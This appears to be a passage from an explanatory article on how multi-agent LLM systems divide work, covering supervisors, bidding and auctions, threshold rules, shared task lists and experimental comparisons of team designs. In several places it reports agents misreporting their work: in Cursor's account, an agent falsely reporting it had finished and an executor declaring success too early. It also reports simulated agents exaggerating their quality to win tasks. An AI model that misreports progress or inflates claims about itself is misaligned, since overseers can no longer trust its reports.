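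People did much of the supervising between groups, setting the directions, watching the results and moving agents to the most promising problem. OpenAI has not disclosed how the 10,000 agents divided the work among themselves. They may have had one supervisor, several layers of supervisors or none. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, an average of more than eight a second, so probably no single agent read them all.

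OpenAI didn't report trying to solve the problem with the same model and fewer agents, so the proof doesn't show that the work needed 10,000 agents or that this way of dividing it was good.

### Bad briefs

A worker usually has only the information in its brief. Ruan and colleagues warn that a supervisor can leave out something essential, or pass on so much that the important part gets lost. In the website example, a worker that isn't told when the slowdown began may use its whole budget examining the wrong week, while one that receives every customer complaint may start investigating complaints about delivery.

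A bad brief does more harm when the worker can't ask the supervisor questions. Kimi K2.5's workers return a single message when they finish, so the supervisor may not discover a misunderstanding until the work is done.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the supervisor using workers' requests for changes. A language model judges whether the supervisor caused the problem behind each request. If the supervisor's brief was ambiguous, it learns from a suggestion for improving the brief, but it is not blamed if the user changed the request halfway through. Small supervisors trained this way succeeded 10.0% more often on average than those trained by existing methods.

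### Hearing of trouble too late

Even a good brief can go out of date while the worker follows it. A website may block the worker, or a tool may fail. If the worker reports only at the end, the supervisor can't help until then.

Feng and colleagues calculate how often help comes in time. Suppose a worker runs for *H* steps, trouble is equally likely to begin at any of them, and the supervisor has to hear of it within *δ* steps to repair the damage. The supervisor hears in time only if the trouble begins during the last *δ* steps, which has probability

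*δ*/*H*

For a run of 100 steps and a limit of 10, the probability is 10%, and the average wait is about 50 steps. Shorter assignments would reduce the wait but require more handoffs. They may also break up work that needs sustained attention.

In Feng and colleagues' system, a worker can pause at any point and send the supervisor a message with its progress, its request and supporting evidence. The supervisor can then change the worker's goal, information, tools or budget, or stop the worker. If the worker continues, it keeps its memory of what it has done. On three benchmarks of long tasks, the system's success rate was on average 9.1% higher than that of the strongest competing system.

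The method depends on workers recognising problems and reporting them. In Cemri and colleagues' example of the failed login, the worker had read that it needed a phone number but didn't tell its supervisor. A worker that is confidently wrong won't pause to report a problem either, so the supervisor also needs a way to check workers that report none.

### Too many workers for one supervisor

Every worker that pauses or finishes takes up some of the supervisor's time. Suppose the supervisor deals with workers one at a time and spends *b* minutes on each task, reading the last result and writing the next brief. If a task takes a worker *w* minutes, the supervisor can keep at most

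1 + *w*/*b*

workers busy. With three minutes for each handoff and an hour for each task, the limit is 21 workers. If the supervisor cuts the tasks down to 15 minutes, the limit falls to six, and any further workers spend time waiting. Sending out several briefs at once raises the limit, but someone still has to read the results.

The workers' results also have to fit into the supervisor's context window. Zhang cites a limit of 100 workers for Kimi K2.5 and 300 for its successor, K2.6. If 100 workers each returned a 2,000-token report, the reports would fill 200,000 tokens of the 256,000-token window used in Kimi K2.5's tests. Shorter reports leave more room, but they may omit details that would reveal a mistake.

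Another answer is to divide supervision among several agents. According to Fortune (2026), the software company Cursor did this when it organised hundreds of agents into "planners", "workers" and "judges". Each extra layer adds handoffs where information can be lost.

### When the supervisor fails

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, notes that a central supervisor makes planning more consistent but can become a single point of failure. The supervisor can replace a worker that crashes, but if the supervisor itself crashes, the workers may finish their current tasks and have nowhere to report the results.

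A supervisor can still make the team more reliable. In the earlier example of ten agents, each with a 5% chance of failing, assigning two agents to every task raised the team's chance of success to 97.5% but doubled the number of assignments. A supervisor that assigns a second agent only when the first fails achieves the same 97.5% with, on average, only 5% more assignments than using one agent per task. If the supervisor also has a 5% chance of failing, the overall success rate is about 93%, and the supervisor accounts for most of the remaining risk.

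Keeping the plan and the workers' results in a file outside the supervisor's context window would let a replacement supervisor carry on after a crash. A supervisor that has misunderstood the goal is harder to replace, because it keeps working and there is no crash to reveal the problem. It can repeat its mistake in every brief it writes, and because the workers see only their own parts of the task, they may all follow their briefs correctly while carrying out the wrong plan.

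## Letting agents choose their own tasks

Under *self-allocation*, agents choose their own tasks instead of getting them all from one supervisor. They may bid for tasks, claim them from a list, or start on whatever has become urgent. This works well only if bids are honest and accurate, agents can see which tasks are free, the tasks are separable, and there is some way to break ties.

### The contract net

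*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) sets out in full a well-known bidding scheme, the contract net, for agents that were computers on a network. An agent with a task to hand out acts as that task's *manager*. It announces the task with a short description, a list of requirements, the information each bid should contain and a deadline. Idle agents compare the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager awards the task to the best bidder, which becomes the *contractor*. A contractor can split its task and announce the parts, so one agent may be a manager and a contractor at the same time.

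Managers and contractors each choose whom to work with. In Smith's simulation of a vehicle-tracking network, sensors preferred the nearest manager to keep communication short, while managers looked for sensors of different types spread over the whole area. The manager also doesn't need a list of agents and their abilities in advance. A new agent can join by listening for announcements and bidding, and if a contractor fails, its manager can announce the task again.

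The scheme can produce a poor assignment even when every bid is correct. In the earlier table of task times, agent A needs 1, 2 and 6 minutes for tasks 1, 2 and 3, B needs 2, 5 and 9, and C needs 7, 6 and 8. Suppose a manager announces the tasks one at a time, gives each to the lowest bidder, and awards all three before any agent finishes a task.

| Order of announcement | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total minutes |
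|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | A (1) | B (5) | C (8) | 14 |
| 2, 1, 3 | B (2) | A (2) | C (8) | 12 |
| 3, 2, 1 | C (7) | B (5) | A (6) | 18 |

Announcing task 1 first gives a total of 14 minutes whichever task comes next, while announcing task 2 first gives the best total, 12 minutes. When A bids 1 minute for task 1, the manager can't tell that A would be better saved for task 2.

Because only idle agents bid, a manager may give a task to a slow agent when a fast one would have been free a minute later. If no agent bids, the manager can ask why. It can then announce the task again later if the agents are busy, or relax the requirements if none is eligible. When the whole network is busy, the procedure can run in reverse, and agents announce when they become free.

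### An auction with rising prices

The order of the announcements matters because an agent that has won a task keeps it. An auction can remove this dependence by letting others outbid the winner. *Auction Algorithms* describes a method that Bertsekas first proposed in 1979. Every task has a price that starts at zero. An agent without a task takes the one with the lowest total of time plus price, even if another agent holds it. It raises the price of that task until its second choice would be just as good, then adds a small fixed amount. An agent that loses its task bids again, and the auction ends when every agent has one.

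The table shows this auction for the same three agents with a step of 0.25. Each number is the agent's time plus the current price.

| Bidder | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 6 | A takes task 1 and sets its price at 1.25 |
| B | 3.25 | 5 | 9 | B takes task 1 from A and raises its price to 3.25 |
| A | 4.25 | 2 | 6 | A takes task 2 and sets its price at 2.5 |
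| C | 10.25 | 8.5 | 8 | C takes task 3 and sets its price at 0.75 |

A starts with task 1, the choice that earlier led to a total of 14 minutes. But B would lose 3 minutes by switching to task 2, while A would lose only 1, so B outbids A for task 1. A then moves to task 2, and the total is 12 minutes. If C bids first, then B, then A, the assignment is the same, because A takes task 2 from C and C moves to task 3.

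With *n* agents and a step of *ε*, the final total is never more than *n* × *ε* worse than the best possible. Here the limit is 0.75 minutes, and since all the times are whole numbers, the result must be the best possible. Any step below 1/*n* gives this guarantee for whole-number times. Without a minimum step, several agents could keep taking the same few equally good tasks from each other forever, because no bid would raise a price. A very small step makes the auction slow, so Bertsekas recommends starting with a large step and reusing the resulting prices as the step shrinks.

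Each agent needs only its own times and the current prices, not the whole cost table, and the method still works if some agents bid using outdated prices. The prices are bookkeeping, and no agent pays them. Like the Hungarian algorithm, though, the auction works only when the tasks don't depend on each other.

### Honest and accurate bids

An agent built on a language model can rarely predict how long a task will take or whether it can complete it. *COALESCE* (2025) notes that such agents' skills are often qualitative and their results uncertain, which makes their bids in a contract net hard to compare. In *Agora* (2026), an auction for language-model agents, each agent reports how confident it is. The auction then corrects that report for past overconfidence or underconfidence and subtracts a penalty for expense and delay. This takes one extra query per task for each eligible agent, so 20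 tasks with 10 agents eligible for each would require 200 queries before any work begins.

An agent rewarded for winning work gains by exaggerating its quality, unlike agents with a shared goal. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) simulated ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Three of them overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45, enough to put their claims above everyone else's. Choosing the agent with the highest claim gave work of quality 0.55 on average, worse than the 0.68 from choosing at random. Choosing by true quality gave 0.95, though no real manager would know each agent's true quality exactly.

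The exaggerators did so much harm because they won every task and were poor workers. Relying on claims was worse than choosing at random in only ten of 36 variations on this set-up, mostly those with many exaggerators and large exaggerations. Prakash also tried three versions of Claude on ten tasks, with the weakest making the highest claim. Relying on claims scored 8.9 out of 10, against 9.3 for choosing at random. But always choosing the best model also scored 9.3, so the tasks were probably too easy for the results to show much about how to choose.

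Payments can give agents a reason to bid their true costs. In a *second-price* auction for work, the lowest bidder gets the task but is paid the second-lowest bid. For task 1, A bids 1 and receives B's bid of 2. Any other bid below 2 would earn A the same amount, and a bid above 2 would lose A a profitable task. B could win by bidding less than 1, but would then be paid 1 for work that costs it 2. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), which tests language models on the same problem, reports that people often fail to bid honestly in sealed auctions of this kind. People do better when the price moves step by step and they only have to decide when to drop out.

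Another approach is to check agents' claims. Prakash proposes labelling each quality score with its source, so that a manager can give more weight to measured results or outside tests than to scores an agent reports for itself. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines audits with scoring to encourage agents to report their confidence truthfully when they compete for work.

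An honest agent can also misjudge its own ability. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to estimate the chance that an agent running on the same model would complete a programming task. Before the work started, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, but its agents completed only 22% of the 100 tasks. An auction that gave each task to the most confident agent would assign almost all of them to Gemini 3 Pro.

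A manager can correct for an agent's general overconfidence by comparing its past estimates with its results. It is harder to correct for an agent that can't tell easy tasks from difficult ones. A model should give a higher estimate for a task it will complete than for one it won't. Gemini 3 Pro did so for 53% of such pairs, GPT-5.2-Codex for 62% and Claude Opus 4.5 for 64%, where guessing would give 50%. After correction, an agent with this little ability to tell tasks apart would make nearly the same bid on every task, and the work would go to whichever agent had the best average record.

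These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may judge their own abilities better. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) similarly found that older models chose poorly which tasks to attempt because they had limited awareness of what they could do.

### Threshold rules

Agents can also divide work without bids or messages. Biologists use *threshold rules* to explain how ants and bees do this. Each task has an urgency, such as the hunger of the larvae, and each worker has its own threshold for responding. In Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg's *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, a worker with threshold *θ* takes up a task of urgency *s* with probability

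*s*² / (*s*² + *θ*²)

An agent has a 50% chance of responding to a task when the task's urgency equals the agent's threshold. If three agents have thresholds of 5, 10 and 20, their chances of responding to a task of urgency 10 are 80%, 50% and 20%. If nobody responds and the urgency rises to 20, the chances become 94%, 80% and 50%. The agent with the lowest threshold usually acts first, and the others join in if it can't keep up.

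*A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* describes the change in urgency from one period to the next as

new urgency = old urgency + *δ* − *α* × (share of agents working on the task)

where *δ* is the rate at which new work arrives and *α* measures how effective the workers are. The urgency stays level when the share of agents at work equals *δ*/*α*. If *δ* is 1 and *α* is 4, that is a quarter of the agents. If twice as much work starts to arrive, the urgency climbs until half of them are working. No agent has to know how many others there are.

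The rule suits a backlog that several agents can work on together, but it works poorly for a job that needs exactly one agent. At an urgency of 10, there is a 42% chance that exactly one of the three agents in the example volunteers, a 50% chance that two or three do and an 8% chance that none do.

Thresholds can also change with experience. Theraulaz and colleagues simulated workers whose threshold for a task fell while they performed it and rose while they didn't. Of five initially identical workers, three came to specialise in one task and two in the other. Specialisation then made the group slower to adapt. When the researchers removed all 50 specialists in one task from a simulated colony of 100, the rest took over that task only if the specialists were gone for more than 1,700 time units.

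How real ants divide their work depends on more than response thresholds. In *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) tracked 120 ant colonies, some of which mixed two types of worker. The simplest model, in which workers differ only in their thresholds, predicted that the types would behave more differently once mixed. This happened with ants of different sizes, but ants of different ages were unaffected and two genetic types became more alike. The model matched the ants' behavior once workers could also differ in efficiency and larvae in how much care they demanded. Efficiency matters to a designer of AI agents because the agent quickest to volunteer may not be good at the task.

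### Claiming tasks from a shared list

Most coding agents that choose their own work take the next free task from a shared list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares such lists to the scent trails of ants, because ants and agents both coordinate by reading and changing their surroundings instead of sending messages.

When agents choose from a plain list, two of them may see the same unclaimed task at the same moment and both start on it. To prevent this, the software has to combine checking and claiming into one step, so that the second agent's claim fails. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the guide to an experimental feature of its coding product, describes a list that uses file locks for this purpose. A lead agent creates the tasks and can either assign them or let the other agents claim them. Agents can claim a task only after the tasks it depends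 on are complete.

The list is useful only while it is accurate. Anthropic warns that agents sometimes finish a task without marking it complete, which blocks every task that depends on it. A person then has to correct the list or ask the lead agent to remind the worker. Cursor's attempt to coordinate agents through a shared file failed.

Agents can interfere with each other even when they work on separate tasks. If two agents edit the same file, one may overwrite the other's changes, so Anthropic advises giving each agent its own set of files. It recommends a single agent for work with many dependencies, and about five or six tasks per agent for work that divides well. Spare tasks keep agents busy and let the lead reassign some if an agent gets stuck.

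### Sixteen agents and the same bug

The compiler project at Anthropic went further by having no lead agent to write the list. Each of Carlini's sixteen agents decided for itself what needed doing. To claim a task, an agent put a small text file in a shared folder and named the file after the task. Git, a program that tracks changes to shared files, managed the folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, git accepted the first claim and the second agent had to pick something else. When an agent finished, it merged its work with everyone else's and deleted the file. A new session then began with no memory of the last, so the agents also kept notes on progress and failed approaches.

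This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent worked on getting it to compile a different small program. The team then moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and progress stopped because compiling the kernel was one huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have.

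The claim files couldn't prevent this, because the agents had no separate tasks to claim. Carlini solved the problem by changing the test to compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, a compiler that already worked, and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel ran, the fault was not in the selected files. If it failed, an agent could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again, until it had narrowed the fault down. If each attempt ruled out half the remaining files, finding one bad file among 1,000 would take about ten attempts.

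Agents with different selections found different bugs, and they could work in parallel again. Some remaining bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs took another round of tests. The method also needed a finished compiler to compare against, which a team building something new would not have.

The agents ran for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. They produced 100,000 lines of code that could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, though one of them required GCC for an early stage. Carlini didn't also run the project with a supervisor or with a single agent on the same budget, so the result shows that self-allocation can work on a large program, but not that it was the best choice. The project also required a good deal of human work. No agent handed out tasks, but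 when the agents got stuck, a person noticed and found a way to divide the problem.

### Settling clashes without negotiating

When the compiler agents claimed the same task, Git accepted whichever claim arrived first. This works well enough when the agents are interchangeable, but when they aren't, it can give the task to the wrong agent. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) tested whether copies of a language model could settle such clashes better without discussing them.

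The agents were simulated robots on a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles. Each map had two to six robots and the same number of goals, and each robot had to reach a different goal. The team's score was the time at which the last robot arrived. Every robot saw the whole map and a table of all the distances. The robots each ranked the goals and exchanged rankings once. When several robots chose the same goal, each separately named the robot that should have it.

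Sinishaw and colleagues illustrate the choice with a smaller grid. Robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H. Robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. G is each robot's first choice, and both receive the same payoff.

| | Robot 2 names robot 1 | Robot 2 names robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 names robot 1 | −8 (robot 1 gets G) | −10 (both claim G) |
| Robot 1 names robot 2 | −11 (neither claims G) | −5 (robot 2 gets G) |

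If they agree, the payoff is minus the number of steps until both arrive. If they disagree, the game lengthens the longest route by a penalty of 6 steps when both claim the goal and 3 when neither does. In the full experiment these penalties were 15 and 7.5. Robot 1 is closer to G, but the team does better if it leaves G to robot 2, which would need 8 steps to reach H. Either agreement is a Nash equilibrium, because a robot that changed its answer alone would lower the payoff for both. The robots therefore have to reach an agreement, preferably the one with the higher payoff.

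The researchers told each robot in its prompt that the others were identical models deciding on their own. If the robots disagreed, they waited one step and answered again with the candidates listed in reverse order. If they still disagreed, the software picked a winner at random. For comparison, the researchers reran every trial with the same initial rankings and a rule that gave the goal to the robot with the lowest number.

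Seven small models produced 8,511 conflicts over 3,500 trials, and 82% of the conflicts involved two robots. The last two columns show the average number of steps until every robot had arrived.

| Model | Agreed at first attempt | Settled at random | Steps, lowest-number rule | Steps, models decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 0.3% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
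| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 0.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 0.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 0.6% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 9.3% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 16.3% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

The two Gemma models came close to the best possible assignment, which would have averaged 13.17 steps. They also usually chose the better agreement, averaging 0.98 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is the best outcome and 0 is the worst equilibrium.

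The robots finished sooner on average with each of the seven models than with the lowest-number rule. These averages probably understate the benefit because they leave out trials in which the robots failed to finish within 100 steps, which happened 37 times under the rule and 9 times when the models decided. But some trials took longer with the models, and Llama 3.2 found the best possible assignment in 135 trials, compared with 145 for the rule.

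The team's speed depended only partly on agreement. Qwen's robots agreed on 95.9% of conflicts, but they had 1,497 of them, more than twice as many as the robots using either Gemma model, because they ranked the goals badly at first. Those poor rankings also left more room for good decisions to improve the result, and Qwen had the largest gain, 2.76 steps.

Part of the high agreement probably comes from the models being copies. They ran without randomness, and their prompts differed only in which robot each was answering for. When copies choose tasks for themselves, this similarity leads them to pick the same one. Here it helped the team, because each copy was naming a winner for the whole group and their answers needed to match. A designer could use the same idea elsewhere by asking agents "Who should do this?" instead of "What do you want to do?"

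The robots' problem was unusually easy in other ways. They all saw the same map, and the software had already worked out the distances and payoffs. A short program could have used this information to pick the best agreement every time, breaking ties by lowest number, and every copy would have made the same choice. The lowest-number rule on its own was a weak comparison because it ignored the distances. A language model's judgement would be more useful for choices that can't be reduced to a table, such as deciding which of two coding agents understands a fault better. But those agents would usually have read different files, so they might name different winners even if they ran on the same model.

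## What direct comparisons of these arrangements have found

Carlini's compiler project used only one arrangement, but two experiments and one company's account of its own trial and error compare several. Their findings about central control seem at first to conflict.

### One agent and four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The revised version of the paper covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The nine models, all now more than a year old, come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

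| Arrangement | Who has the whole goal | How the agents work | Average success | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | The agent | It does everything itself | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Unclear | Three agents work without contact, and their outputs are simply joined together | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Centralised | The supervisor | A supervisor directs three workers for up to five rounds | 46.3% | 27.7 |
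| Decentralised | Every agent | Three agents debate for three rounds and agree on an answer | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | The supervisor | A supervisor directs workers, who can also exchange some messages | 45.2% | 44.3 |

It is unclear whether each independent agent's goal is a sub-task or the whole task. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a blog post about the earlier version, describe these agents as working on sub-tasks. The paper, however, compares them to an ensemble, where each agent usually attempts the whole task. Agents do not claim tasks from a list in any of the teams, so "decentralised" here means that agents debate, not that they choose their own tasks.

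On average, neither a supervisor nor a debate made much difference, but their effects varied widely between benchmarks. The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
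| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

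Kim and colleagues read the records of individual runs to explain their results. To make a stone wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, since looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could see the inventory. The financial questions divided more naturally, since one worker could read the news while another read company filings and a third considered the effect on operations.

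Even the independent agents, which had no supervisor and exchanged no messages, beat the single agent by 57% on the financial questions, so most of the gain on that benchmark probably came from having several agents search at once.

All the arrangements used the same prompts and tools. Kim and colleagues also report matching the average number of reasoning tokens across arrangements, at about 4,800 per attempt. But the centralised teams took almost four times as many turns as single agents and had only a third as many successes per token. Since their success rates were almost equal, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens in total. Some of the gain on financial questions may come from this extra computation. The losses on PlanCraft are harder to attribute to unequal computation, because the teams did worse despite using more.

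### Seventeen times the errors?

This research found *error amplification* of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. Kim and Liu describe it as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result, and they credit the supervisor with catching mistakes before they spread.

The revised paper defines error amplification as the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the records. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time, single agents 53.4% and centralised teams 53.7%. Independent agents therefore failed 1.18 times as often as single agents, not 17 times as often. Once Kim and colleagues had allowed for their other measures, such as efficiency, error amplification by itself did not significantly predict success (*p* = 0.66).

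The supervisor may still have helped. Centralised teams left out necessary context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent agents. But the comparison favours the supervisor, because the independent design had no step for checking the three outputs or voting on them, and a company could add a vote without adding a supervisor.

### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to all 260 results to predict how well an arrangement would do. In part of this formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

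0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when *P* is 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%. Below that level, extra agents should help. Above it, they should do harm, because there is less left to improve and coordination costs as much as before.

The rule correctly predicts whether a team will beat a single agent on most of the six benchmarks, but it doesn't predict the size of the gain well. Single agents scored about 34% on both Terminal-Bench and Finance Agent. The best team scored 1.7% higher than the single agent on Terminal-Bench and 80.8% higher on Finance Agent.

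The threshold is uncertain. The 0.040 could easily be zero or negative, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The 0.236 is statistically significant if all 260 results are treated as independent (*p* = 0.004), but not after correcting for the fact that they come from only six benchmarks (*p* = 0.105). In a further check, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases, but each case used only 20 tasks, so the individual success rates could be off by about 20 percentage points.

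The full formula has an R² of 0.373 on results not used to fit it, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 no better than always guessing the average. A much simpler formula, based only on the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination improve predictions very little. The formula for the earlier version, which used four benchmarks, had an R² of 0.513.

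The formula correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases, but those cases came from the same benchmarks. Kim and colleagues also tested it on three newer models, using BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that the hybrid team would do best for all three, but a centralised or decentralised team did better each time. The gains from using a team did fit the 45% rule. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%.

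### Later tests of teams against single agents

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on customer service, with a language model playing the customer. In the team, a supervisor talked to the customer, a second agent used the company's database and a third gave advice on policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task that passed the paper's technical checks, and about as well in the other. The rule predicted that the team would do better in two of the 13, where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

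This team's supervisor couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and 13% of its orders to change a record named a tool that didn't exist. The database agent carried out only a quarter of all the orders to change a record exactly as written. Many conversations also ended because the team used up its token budget. Without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times the usual number of tokens. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of a bad handoff than about supervisors in general. It also used small models, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

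*When to Use Subagents* (2026), which covers models from the second half of 2026, reports that general-purpose multi-agent methods did worse than one agent on a newer version of Terminal-Bench and on a test of building whole code repositories. This was true of both GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The paper concludes that the benefit of a team depends on the structure of the task. Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion with older models.

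*PACE* (2026) pools the results of earlier studies. Across 358 comparisons with a single agent that answered once, teams were about three percentage points behind on average, and ahead in 37% of cases. Against single agents that could make several attempts, teams were five points behind on average. One earlier study supplied half of the first set of comparisons, but teams were still about four points behind in the second set without it. Zarov and colleagues' results with Avalon-M1 agree with this, since most of that team's gain in accuracy came from using more tokens.

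A good division of the work can produce large gains even when the average result is poor. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a task with a lot of material to read, on which GPT-5 scored 57.0 alone and 96.5 when an expert had designed the split. Frameworks that generated their own teams failed on the same task.

### A fixed order with self-chosen roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of dividing roles among agents that wrote solutions to invented business problems, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. It focused mainly on four protocols. The scores run from 0.25 to 1.

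| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What an agent sees before it chooses or works | Pilot, 8 agents | Later test, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for all the others | Its assignment | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Each agent, in a fixed order | All the work that earlier agents have finished | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | Each agent, after all have announced their intentions | The others' intentions | 0.510 | Not reported |
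| Shared | Each agent, all at the same time | The roles agents took in past tasks | 0.503 | Not reported |

Dochkina's two main results come from different experiments. The 44% advantage over full autonomy (0.724 against 0.503) comes from the pilot, where the agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini. The 14% advantage over central assignment (0.875 against 0.767) comes from the later test, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, two models with downloadable weights, that advantage was about 12%. Central assignment also beat full autonomy by 27% in the pilot, a comparison that the headline results leave out.

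Dochkina attributes the success of the fixed order to the information it gives each agent. An agent that can read the work completed so far can identify what is still missing. Under full autonomy, several agents may take the same role. Announcing intentions first helped very little, perhaps because two agents that announce the same role may both switch to another.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of what agents could see from the effect of who chose their roles. The coordinator's workers worked at the same time and couldn't read each other's results. A coordinator that assigned roles in sequence, with each worker reading the earlier work, might have done just as well. The fixed order is also slow, because sixteen agents have to work one after another, while the coordinator's team needs only two stages, planning and then the work.

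The evidence that weaker models need more structure is limited. In a separate test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when agents organised themselves freely and 0.574 with fixed roles, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 when self-organised and 0.574 with fixed roles. Dochkina interprets this as a threshold of ability below which self-organisation does harm. But GLM-5 is also one of the three models that did better when agents chose their own roles in a fixed order than when they followed a coordinator. It seems to have needed some structure, though not necessarily assigned roles.

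A language model judged all the solutions, giving each one 1 to 4 points on each of accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. In the later test, the two scores were about 14 and about 12.3 out of 16. The same model, GPT-5.4, judged both sides, but no human checked its scores and nobody carried out the plans. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may prefer wordy answers. That could favour the fixed order, in which each agent can add to what the others have written.

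No one appears to have repeated this experiment on models from the second half of 2026. The closest later work is *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which used an older model, Qwen3-Next-80B. The study sent some parts of each task to a group with a supervisor and the rest to a group without one, and varied the proportions and the size of the parts. In five of six settings, some mixture did better than either arrangement alone.

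That is weak evidence for mixed arrangements, because the comparison included 13 mixtures and only two pure arrangements. If all 15 were equally good, a mixture would come first by chance 13 times in 15, or in about five settings out of six.

### Cursor's four designs

Cursor organised hundreds of agents into planners and workers after other designs had failed. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes the company's attempts to have agents build a web browser from scratch. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 lost track of the work and kept reporting that it had finished. Cursor then switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2, and began to build teams of agents.

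In the first design, agents of equal status chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Some agents kept the lock too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

Cursor then removed the locks and had the software reject an edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for getting a large feature to work.

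The second design had a fixed plan. A planner set out the work, a lead agent called the executor gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to start another round. An agent was now responsible for the result, but each round took as long as its slowest worker. The team also couldn't change the plan when it found a problem, so some agents continued in the wrong direction until the next round.

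To make the team more flexible, Cursor merged planning into the executor's job and let it assign tasks continuously. The executor then had to plan, explore the code, assign tasks, check on workers, review and merge their changes, and decide when the project was finished. It began to stop at random, do the work itself and declare success too early. Lin concludes that it had too many roles at once.

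In the final design, a main planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can give part of the project to another planner, which can divide that part again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the program and doesn't communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, the planner that requested the task receives a report of the work and any concerns or discoveries. The planner can then change its plans without waiting for the other workers.

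Cursor also tried having one agent check and merge all the work. This agent delayed the hundreds of workers, so Cursor removed it. Requiring every change to be free of errors caused similar delays, because many agents would try to fix the same small mistake. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and recommends fixing the remaining ones before release.

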